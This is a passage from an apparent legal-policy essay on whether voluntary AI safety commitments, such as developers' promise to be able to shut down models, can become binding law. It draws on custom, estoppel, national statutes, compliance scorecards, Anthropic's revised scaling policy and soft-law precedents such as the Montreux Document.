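In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, Denmark and the Netherlands failed to establish *opinio juris*. They argued that custom obliged West Germany to accept seabed boundaries at an equal distance from the neighbouring coasts, and cited some fifteen instances in which states had drawn boundaries that way. The judges reasoned that more than half of the states concerned had joined a 1958 convention that contained the method, or were about to, and so were presumably applying the convention. They found no evidence that the other states had drawn their boundaries that way because they felt legally compelled to.

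An AI commitment could fail to become customary law for the same reason, even if everybody kept it. If forty governments passed laws requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, and each minister told parliament that the law implemented a voluntary pledge, there would be forty instances of practice but no evidence of *opinio juris*. The Commission's commentary excludes practice that states consider themselves legally free to follow or disregard, and adds that a statement made at the time can cancel the practice's effect. A government that keeps a promise while insisting that it has no duty to do so does not help to create that duty, even if it makes the world safer.

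Governments often sign a declaration because they have assurances that it leaves their legal position unchanged. Those same assurances are evidence against a customary rule, which makes it harder for soft law to become binding by itself. A customary rule could still form later if the forty governments began to say that international law requires such laws and to protest when another state had none, because the practice would already exist.

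### What UN resolutions can and cannot prove

The UN General Assembly cannot legislate for states, but its resolutions can show what states believe the law to be. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution does this depends on its content, the conditions in which states adopted it, and whether they accepted it as a legal rule. The Court also said that a series of resolutions may show that this acceptance has developed over time.

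The Assembly had been passing resolutions against nuclear weapons since 1961, when it declared by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, that using them would violate the UN Charter. Despite this legal wording, the Court found that the resolutions fell short of establishing *opinio juris*, because several had passed with substantial numbers of votes against and abstentions. Some states also argued that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945 because doing so was illegal. The nuclear powers replied that circumstances that might justify using one had not arisen, and that they had never given up the right. Because states disagreed so deeply about why the weapons had not been used, the Court could not treat fifty years of non-use as acceptance of a ban.

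By this standard, resolution 80/23 on human control over nuclear command systems is weak evidence of custom, because every state with nuclear weapons opposed it or abstained. It could become the first of a series, but at least some of those states would need to support the later resolutions.

The Commission concluded in 2018 (Conclusion 12) that a resolution of an international organisation or a conference "cannot, of itself, create a rule of customary international law", though it may provide evidence of a rule or contribute to its development. What states say when they vote also counts. Türkiye used this rule to protect itself when it stated in Geneva that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the report as custom.

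Some General Assembly resolutions have led to binding law. Thürer gives the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Assembly adopted in 1948 as a mere recommendation, with several important states abstaining. It later formed the basis for human rights treaties and rules of customary law. The Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space led to binding law faster, and most of its principles were in a treaty four years later. It had passed unanimously, with the support of the only two countries then able to put a satellite into orbit. The American delegate said that its principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet Union promised to respect them.

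Nothing comparable exists for AI. The United States and China support the New Delhi Declaration, but it prohibits nothing. The Paris Declaration does set limits, but neither country supports it.

### Tracing the off switch

Developers' promise to be able to shut down their models is a good candidate for changing what the law requires, because it is one of the more concrete commitments in the Paris Declaration and goes beyond current law.

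The declaration does not mention a treaty that it could be used to interpret. Developers made the promise, and under the Commission's conclusions, companies' conduct does not count as practice in applying a treaty, though it can help in assessing what states have done. In any case, the nine governments could not have settled the meaning of a worldwide treaty among themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention offers the most realistic opportunity for a non-binding commitment to change what the law requires. Its parties adopt shared understandings by consensus at regular review conferences. The convention's main ban covers developing, producing and keeping biological weapons but does not mention using them. In 1996 the parties declared that use would effectively violate it as well. A future conference could agree that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include ensuring that developers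 can shut down any model able to guide someone through producing a biological weapon. That would be a plausible interpretation because the article already lets states judge what is necessary. Requiring an off switch on every frontier model, including those with no knowledge of biology, would look like an amendment, and any one of the almost 190 parties could block it by objecting.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI lets its parties recommend how to interpret it, so it could serve the same purpose for human rights and democracy. But its research exemption excludes much of what the Paris promise covers. The parties could interpret the exemption narrowly, but they would have to amend the treaty to remove it.

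The standard of care is the most promising route, but it depends on whether states accept that their duty to prevent cross-border harm covers AI. It also needs a definition of a working off switch, because the declaration's examples are too loose for a judge to decide whether a particular mechanism is good enough. A technical standard could specify who must be able to trigger a shutdown, how quickly every copy under the developer's control must stop, and how often the developer must rehearse the shutdown. If the governments of the main developers then wrote that standard into their rules, a court could judge whether a state had been careless by comparing its conduct with those rules.

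National courts have sometimes required a precaution that hardly anyone was taking. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges that sank in a gale, because the tugs had no working radio to receive the forecast. Few tug companies provided radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. An off switch for a model that runs on the developer's own servers seems similar, at least if it is cheap and reliable. International judges have been more cautious and have usually looked for signs that states accept a standard, so an argument from *The T.J. Hooper* would help a claimant but probably would not win the case alone.

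A claimant who won would still not establish a strict duty to install an off switch, because a government could defend itself by proving that other safeguards protected its neighbours equally well. But as shutdown mechanisms became normal, that would be harder to prove for a model that nobody could shut down.

Custom is the furthest away, because both of its elements, state practice and *opinio juris*, are missing. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promise for ten years, that would not be state practice. State practice would begin when governments passed laws requiring a shutdown mechanism, or refused to license models without one. For *opinio juris*, those governments would also have to say that international law obliges them to do this. The best evidence would be a protest by one state against another. If Canada complained that another state had acted unlawfully by letting a company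 train a model that could not be shut down, and that state denied the facts but not the rule, lawyers could begin to argue that the rule existed.

The nine Paris states could develop such a rule among themselves more quickly, because the Commission accepts that a customary rule can apply among just a limited number of states. Each would still have to accept it as law. The rule would bind France and Britain but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

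If a general rule began to form, the United States could exempt itself from it by objecting clearly, publicly and persistently before the rule was established. Its absence from the Paris signing would not be enough, because nobody there claimed that international law requires an off switch, so there was not yet a rule to object to.

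## What follows when a signatory does less than it promised?

If Norway never opens the confidential whistleblower channels it promised in Paris, the other signatories may be annoyed, but they cannot demand reparation. Under articles that the International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act only when its conduct breaches an international obligation that binds it. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* explains that responsibility "results exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law". Norway's promise goes beyond what international law requires, so Norway would break its word without committing a wrongful act.

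### What other states may do about it

A state injured by a breach of law may respond with countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing one of its own duties towards the state responsible. Article 49 allows this only against a state that has committed a wrongful act. Canada would therefore breach an aviation treaty if it suspended Norwegian airlines' landing rights under that treaty to put pressure on Norway over its missing channels.

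Retorsion remains available, because it consists of unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway. Canada could criticise Norway in public, cancel a ministerial visit or leave Norway out of a joint exercise in testing AI models, provided no treaty entitles Norway to take part. Switzerland stated in 2021 that states may use retorsion whether or not anyone has violated international law, and the Czech Republic's examples of it include visa restrictions and the suspension of treaty negotiations. Both statements are in a collection of governments' views on how international law applies to hostile acts in computer networks, kept by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. These measures favour states that have something to withhold, so Britain could use them more effectively against Sierra Leone, for example by excluding it from Britain's testing programme, than Sierra Leone could against Britain.

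The consequences are different if the broken promise restated existing law. If a state promises not to aim AI weapons at civilians and then does so, it owes reparation regardless of the declaration's status. A lawyer bringing the claim would rely on the treaty or customary law, and would mention the declaration mainly to show that the government understood its duty.

When a state breaks a promise that specifies what existing law requires, the legal consequence depends on what the state did instead. For example, an army might promise to test its targeting software in the terrain where it will fight. If it skips the tests but checks every target by another method that works as well, it has broken the promise but not the law. If it skips the tests and does nothing else, it has probably failed to take feasible precautions, and the injured state can bring a claim for that failure.

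None of this applies directly to companies, since the Commission's articles cover only states. If OpenAI trained a model without the shutdown mechanism it promised, no state could take countermeasures against OpenAI. A state that suffered harm would have to show that the United States had failed in its own duty of care.

### When another state relied on the promise

Estoppel prevents a government from going back on a clear statement if another state was entitled to rely on it, did so, and would be worse off as a result. The statement need not have been clearly binding when the government made it, so the doctrine could matter for a voluntary declaration.

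The most helpful precedent concerns the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. In 1965 Britain wanted to separate them from Mauritius, then its colony, for a military base. It promised Mauritian ministers that it would return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence, keep fishing rights available as far as practicable, and preserve the benefit of any oil or minerals for Mauritius. In 2010 Britain declared a marine reserve around the islands, and Mauritius took Britain to arbitration. The tribunal held in 2015 that Britain could no longer deny that these promises bound it, because it had repeated them for decades after Mauritius became independent and Mauritius had relied on them. The arbitrators thought estoppel, the doctrine they applied, was meant for just this kind of commitment, where it is unclear whether the government originally intended to take on a legal duty.

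Most claims of estoppel fail. In 1984 Canada tried to hold the United States to a letter in which a mid-level American official had seemed to accept a seabed boundary between the two countries. A chamber of the International Court of Justice found that an official at that level, writing about a technical matter, could not commit his government on a boundary. In the *North Sea* cases, the Court saw no evidence that West Germany's conduct had led Denmark or the Netherlands to change their position to their detriment. Bolivia's estoppel argument against Chile failed in 2018 for the same lack of proof.

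An AI case would need unusual facts. Suppose British ministers assure Sierra Leone in writing every year that Britain will send it full test results for every major model. Sierra Leone cancels its own testing unit to save money. Britain then stops sending results without notice, and a dangerous model comes into use in Freetown. Sierra Leone would have clear statements by people with authority, and a loss. It would have most difficulty showing that it was *entitled* to rely on the assurances. If the ministers had described them as voluntary, Britain could answer that Sierra Leone knew the risk. The Paris text alone would not be enough, because its promise covers only "non-sensitive findings".

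### Keeping a promise at another state's expense

A commitment can also cause a legal problem when its signatories keep it. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar undertaking for peaceful biology, and requires the parties to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the convention.

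Exporting countries have agreed among themselves on stricter terms for their sales. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Under them, members have been expected since 2011 to sell uranium enrichment technology only to countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its parties to accept that protocol. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, coordinates controls on exports such as pathogens and fermenters in much the same way.

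Iran and many other developing countries have long complained that export-control groups demand more than the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention do. They argue that they gave up nuclear and biological weapons in return for access to the technology, and that a group of exporters has since changed the terms without them. The exporters answer that the treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire the weapons, and that they use export controls to comply.

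For any single sale, the exporters have the better legal argument. The treaty duty to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange does not entitle a country to a particular centrifuge, and an exporter may fairly ask what the buyer will do with it. But the exporters' voluntary guidelines cannot reduce any country's treaty rights. If a supplier refused every request from a country that had kept all its obligations, little would seem to remain of the duty, and the guidelines would not excuse the refusals. When governments wanted to oblige Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, they went to the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members.

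A state may also limit its own rights. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium. That agreement is a treaty, so enrichment would breach it. If the Emirates had made the same promise in a summit declaration, they would have kept the legal right to enrich.

The same reasoning applies to AI restrictions that a few states agree on. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty in which the NATO members and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and expects the parties to press other states to join. Neither a treaty nor a declaration could impose the cap on a state such as Brazil without its consent. The parties could refuse to sell Brazil advanced chips, but only as far as their trade agreements with Brazil allow.

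In biology, such a restriction would most clearly affect an existing treaty right. Suppose twelve governments agree to withhold AI models that design viruses for use in gene therapy from any country without strict laboratory oversight. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that lacks such oversight could complain under Article X. The twelve governments' defence would be strong if the condition related to a real danger and any country could meet it, but weak if they withheld the models whatever the applicant did.

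### How national law takes up voluntary promises

For a company, the consequences of breaking a safety promise depend mainly on national law, which has changed quickly since 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. The Seoul companies had already promised to publish such frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

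California's law makes a developer's voluntary promises enforceable without settling what they must contain. The attorney general can enforce "we will pause training if a model passes this test" but not "we may consider pausing," so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to remove firm promises from the framework. The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. The duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single maximum fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of them.

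New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. The Paris Declaration sets no reporting deadline, so New York's law will be much stricter on this point. But as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out, neither state's law requires substantive safeguards or lets a regulator stop a release.

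In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how, so in the terms used for international commitments, it *specifies* the Act. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not, such as Meta, must show this by other adequate means.

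A company that signs the code and then ignores it loses its easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission can ask how else it does so. Just Security objects that neither the Act nor the code sets a required level of risk reduction, so companies still largely decide how much is enough. This is a weakness, but a regulator can at least reject a company's answer, a power no signatory of the Paris text has.

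Voluntary practices can also become law through lawsuits. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers had outsiders attack a model before its release, a victim could use that against a developer that didn't, even if it had never promised to do so.

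### When is a false promise unlawful?

Breaking a public promise is not usually illegal in itself. Misstating facts is riskier, for instance if a company says it has tested a model when it has not, or that it is keeping a promise it has abandoned. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue listed companies that misled them.

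A lawsuit against Nike shows that a company can be sued over statements it makes in press releases and letters. Nike used both in the 1990s to defend itself against reports of abuse in its suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued, alleging that its statements about working conditions were false. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled four to three that the case could proceed, because it considered the statements commercial speech. Nike settled the following year, so no court decided whether the statements were true.

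A promise about the future is harder to challenge, since the company may have meant it at the time. The claimant has to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it continued to advertise the promise after dropping it. A company that openly changes its policy is therefore legally safer than one that quietly stops following it.

### What the scorecards found

The most systematic study of whether companies keep their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that fifteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. The study divides them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models or runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company,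 using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The average for protecting model weights from theft was very low. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results, because they count Palantir as scoring zero in one place and give it full marks in another.

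A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have kept its promise without publishing evidence, which would be understandable for security measures, since the details could help a thief. The scores can also be too generous. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they make no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse from detection.

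The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because the companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories in its tracker just after that deadline. Ten had not kept the promise in full, six of those ten got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the tracker's results as six companies meeting the commitments in full, four in part, and six not at all.

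By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework and six, including Mistral AI and the three Chinese signatories, had none, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies broke the promise, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

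Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there cannot explain those. The other nine frameworks came later. Around the deadline, Wildeford listed new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had published none. This is decent evidence that a specific promise with a date can get companies to produce a document, but weaker evidence that the companies became safer. Even the first claim is doubtful for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored well because their business practices already fitted the promises.

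Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so overly strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores. Many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them, and no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

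These scores measure how firmly a company commits itself on paper, so a developer with excellent safeguards would score badly if its framework were short. A developer could also score well by writing a strong framework and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although its framework had committed it to share them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

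Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. In this study, Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a tracker whose criteria also cover research and other conduct, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Neither set of scores establishes which company is safer. And because all of these trackers grade companies, they don't measure whether governments kept their own promises.

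### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A scorecard can record a broken promise, but a company can also change the promise before breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards could not keep up. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits that commitment.

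Anthropic (2026) explained why it changed its policy. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, because its models now did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that one company alone might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place, such as security that could resist the world's most capable spy agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

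Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still thought Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

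Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Their complaint about trust is fair, because people decided whether to work for Anthropic or defend it partly on the basis of that promise. It is much harder to find a law that Anthropic broke. The policy was its own, no other party had a contractual right to the pause, and it announced the change openly.

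At Seoul, Anthropic also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* allows signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if they publish their reasons, and those paragraphs include this promise. One could object that a company may change its approach to a goal but not drop the goal. On the more natural reading, though, Anthropic did what the text asks of a company that changes course.

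SB 53 similarly requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic may not have needed to rely on this rule for its scaling policy, because it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties. A company that keeps two documents can make ambitious promises in one while risking fines only over the other.

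Leaving a treaty is slower than changing a voluntary policy. As Finke explains, a party can normally withdraw only as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the others, and withdrawal clauses usually require notice. The NPT requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. Anthropic's new policy took effect the day it was published, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July.

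Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, published grades from seven outside reviewers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, but anyone can check whether a published policy has changed.

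Google DeepMind and xAI had loosened their frameworks before Anthropic did. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2025, lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors' models. Between February and August of that year, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework's passages on outside testing and reporting. Neither company had given a clear justification for its changes.

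## Does asking for more without a treaty strengthen or weaken the law?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause as soon as it announced the change, which a party to a treaty normally could not do. But if the promise had bound the company for years, its lawyers would probably have insisted on a weaker one. Scholars debated this trade-off between how binding a commitment is and how much it demands long before anyone applied it to AI, and older declarations on security companies, hacking, bombing and satellites offer some evidence of how it plays out in practice.

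### The case for leaving out the law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law by three features: precise rules, a binding obligation, and a third party, such as a court, with authority to interpret the rules. Drafters can weaken any of these separately. Abbott and Snidal argue that states, firms and activists often prefer the softer forms, and not only as a stopgap before a treaty.

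A text on AI can therefore be precise without being binding. A declaration could say that developers should be able to stop every copy of a model on their own servers within ten minutes, and still create no legal duty. The Paris shutdown promise is soft in all three respects, but it only had to be non-binding for both OpenAI and Norway to sign it.

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its substance (how much change it requires) and its structure (its provisions for checking compliance). He argues that governments trade these off against one another, so insisting on a binding agreement may produce a weaker one. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty on nuclear warheads that, according to the White House, codified cuts the two presidents had already announced. The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital had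 no legal force, but it set a minimum for international banks of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted its approach in their own rules.

A treaty can be both binding and demanding. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 binds its parties and has made them phase out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Andrew Guzman, another international lawyer, thinks legal form hardly matters. In *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, Raustiala (2008) summarises Guzman's view that making an agreement binding is like writing it "on special red paper" to show that everyone is serious. States can also show this by accepting inspections or staking their reputation. Raustiala only partly agrees. Inspections cannot replace one effect of a binding agreement, since only a breach of law entitles an injured state to reparation or countermeasures.

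### What the critics fear

The French lawyer Prosper Weil made the classic case against soft law in 1983. He objected to theories that gave some legal force to texts states had never accepted as law, such as UN resolutions. Knop (2020), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Prosper Weil*, explains that Weil feared a drift "toward the relative and the random", which would leave international law unable to serve its purpose of helping very different states coexist.

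A legal adviser in a defence ministry may have to consult Additional Protocol I, the Geneva experts' report, the Political Declaration on military AI and the A Coruña principles. If each is binding to some degree, she cannot tell the minister which sentences would expose the country to a legal claim. José Alvarez, an American international lawyer whom Knop quotes, thinks Weil saw this problem before most others did.

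Weil also worried that power would go to the developing countries that then held a majority in the UN General Assembly, while Alvarez worries more about powerful states that use soft law to get their way. There are examples of both in AI. In Resolution 80/23, countries without nuclear weapons tried to limit those that have them, and an agreement among chip exporters would limit everyone else.

Weil's argument is strong against the idea that a text can be partly binding, but much weaker against a text that is open about both asking for more than the law and having no legal force. Raustiala sees advantages in non-binding pledges but also rejects half-binding ones, so one can keep Weil's sharp line between binding and non-binding texts and still want ambitious declarations. Alvarez (2020) points out in *The Relativity Apocalypse Is Nigh* that Weil himself accepted that soft norms may sometimes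 influence states more than hard law does. Another contributor to the symposium, Paola Gaeta, finds that the general collapse Weil feared has not happened, and that international law continues "with its usual failures and successes".

Careless wording can also weaken a specific existing rule. In 2015 a UN group of experts on cyber security put two rules into one sentence, which UNIDIR's *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019) reproduces. States "must not" use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts through computer networks, and they "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts. The second rule closely resembles what the International Court of Justice called an obligation in *Corfu Channel*. A government that tolerates a ransomware gang can now argue that the experts deliberately avoided "must" in the second rule, since they used it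 in the first.

If the duty already covers computer networks, the weaker verb cannot repeal it. The experts may have chosen that verb only to avoid promising a result that no government can guarantee. But they could also have avoided this by writing that states *must take reasonable measures*, which limits what states have to do without making the duty optional.

Critics also fear that a declaration will take the place of a treaty. Ministers who have signed a declaration can tell their parliaments that they have dealt with the problem, and opponents of binding rules can argue that a treaty is no longer needed. This concern is hard to test, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the declaration.

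### Good compliance with easy promises

Supporters of soft law point out that states often keep promises nobody can enforce. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes similarly found that states generally complied with treaties, that punishment had little to do with it, and that most failures came from vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected change. They recommended addressing these failures with advice, money and transparency.

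Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept most of the findings but not the conclusion. They compare the reasoning behind it to that of a school board member who wants to show that cutting rehearsals does no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

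States also choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore only mean that the agreement required little. To control for this, Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's *depth*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Their model shows why depth matters. Two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff and would both gain from a joint cut, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, the other raises its tariff again for a number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their numerical example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

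A commitment's depth is how much it changes behavior, which is different from whether it adds to the law. If a developer already has a working shutdown mechanism, its promise to have one goes beyond international law but has no depth. A party to Protocol I that has never reviewed its weapons makes a deep commitment if it promises to start, even though the promise only restates its legal duty. AI companies' compliance scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each company would have done anyway.

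The model allows for deep agreements that are not binding, because states in it retaliate by withdrawing cooperation, and a state may lawfully stop keeping a political promise whenever it likes. With AI, however, withdrawing cooperation may hurt the state that retaliates. If China stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities, Britain would gain little by stopping too. It would do better to withhold something else, such as access to its test results.

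The model also does not fit every promise. Downs and colleagues limit their argument to agreements that restrain behaviour states are tempted to continue. Governments that agree on a common format for incident reports, for example, have much less reason to cheat.

### Montreux: the law in one part, advice in another

In 2008, seventeen governments, including those of the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, agreed on a text about private military and security companies. The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) reprints it with a commentary. The text contains 27 statements of existing law in Part One and 73 good practices in Part Two.

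The Montreux Document words legal obligations and good practices differently. Part One says that states "have an obligation", for example not to hire a company to run a prisoner-of-war camp. In Part Two, most practices start with an infinitive, such as "to require" or "to assess", although a few use "should". The introduction to Part Two says that no state is legally obliged to adopt any particular practice, and the preface says that nobody should read the document as limiting or enhancing existing obligations. Part One lists only "certain" obligations, so a government cannot argue that a duty does not exist because the list omits it.

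This protects the law well, but it does not separate good practices that spell out what the law already requires from those that add to it. Part Two includes both kinds. Training guards in international humanitarian law (IHL) is one way for a state that hires a company to meet its duty to ensure respect for that law. Making the company itself criminally liable goes further, since a state can meet its duty to punish war crimes by prosecuting the people who committed them. According to the commentary, only some states have corporate criminal liability.

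States can also disagree about what the law is even when a document sets it out in a separate part. Part One says that even states with no connection to a company must, within their power, ensure respect for IHL. The United States helped draft that sentence, but it denies that the Geneva Conventions make it responsible for how others fight.

According to *The Montreux Document*, a page by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), 61 states and three international organisations now support the text. It also served as a basis for an industry code, which ICRC's *Montreux Document in a Nutshell* explains is binding on the companies that join. Switzerland later made membership of that code compulsory for security companies operating abroad from its territory. The Montreux Document was not the only cause of this requirement. In FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, a Swiss official says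 the legislation gained additional impetus from the arrival of the British company Aegis when Switzerland had no federal rules for such firms.

Governments that supported the Montreux Document did not always act on it. Five years after Montreux, Buckland and Burdzy found in *Progress and Opportunities, Five Years On* that laws often did not clearly cover companies' conduct abroad, licensing offices lacked resources, and some governments gave more weight to price than to training or past conduct. They worked for DCAF, a Geneva foundation that promotes the document, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures. In July 2026, DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* reported that serious gaps in accountability remained.

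Montreux is also a partial test of whether a declaration replaces a treaty. Its sponsors avoided a treaty because they expected one to take many years. In March 2009, six months after Montreux, the UN Human Rights Council asked a working group to report on a draft binding instrument, so the declaration did not end the effort to write a treaty. States are still negotiating, and at the April 2026 session some complained about conflicts with their national law and the burden on lawful businesses. Those objections would exist without Montreux, so the slow progress is weak evidence that the declaration displaced a treaty. It better supports the sponsors' expectation that a treaty would take many years.

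### The cyber norms: asking for restraint and taking it back

A general disclaimer separates the UN's eleven 2015 norms for state behaviour in computer networks from international law. In 2021 a working group open to all UN members agreed that norms do not replace or alter legal obligations and "do not seek to limit or prohibit action" that international law otherwise allows.

The first statement protects existing duties, much as the Montreux preface does. The second causes a problem, because a norm that limits no lawful action cannot restrict states more than the law already does. Under one of the eleven norms, states should not harm the information systems of another country's authorised computer emergency teams. Suppose an intelligence agency takes such a team offline for an hour, without lasting damage. Britain has argued that international law contains no general rule of sovereignty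 that forbids every intrusion of this kind, while France takes a stricter view. On Britain's view, the norm seems to rule out something the law may allow, but under the second statement it does not.

The disclaimer matters less for norms that call on states to act. A state that ignores another's request for help during a cyberattack may not be breaking any law, so the norm that states should respond to such requests can still go further than the law.

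The formula has lasted politically. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* notes that the expert group of 2016 and 2017 failed to produce a report, but that its successor reached consensus in 2021 despite severe tension among its members. In July 2025, states agreed to set up a permanent UN mechanism on cyber security, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes as the first of its kind.

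The content was less impressive. According to *UN Norms*, an analysis by the British think tank RUSI, the negotiators left out espionage and discussed offensive operations only in general terms, which made agreement possible but excluded the most important threats. States have discussed norms and law under separate agenda items for years, but UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) finds that the talks still don't clearly separate voluntary expectations from mandatory rules.

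### Explosive weapons: one verb for old and new

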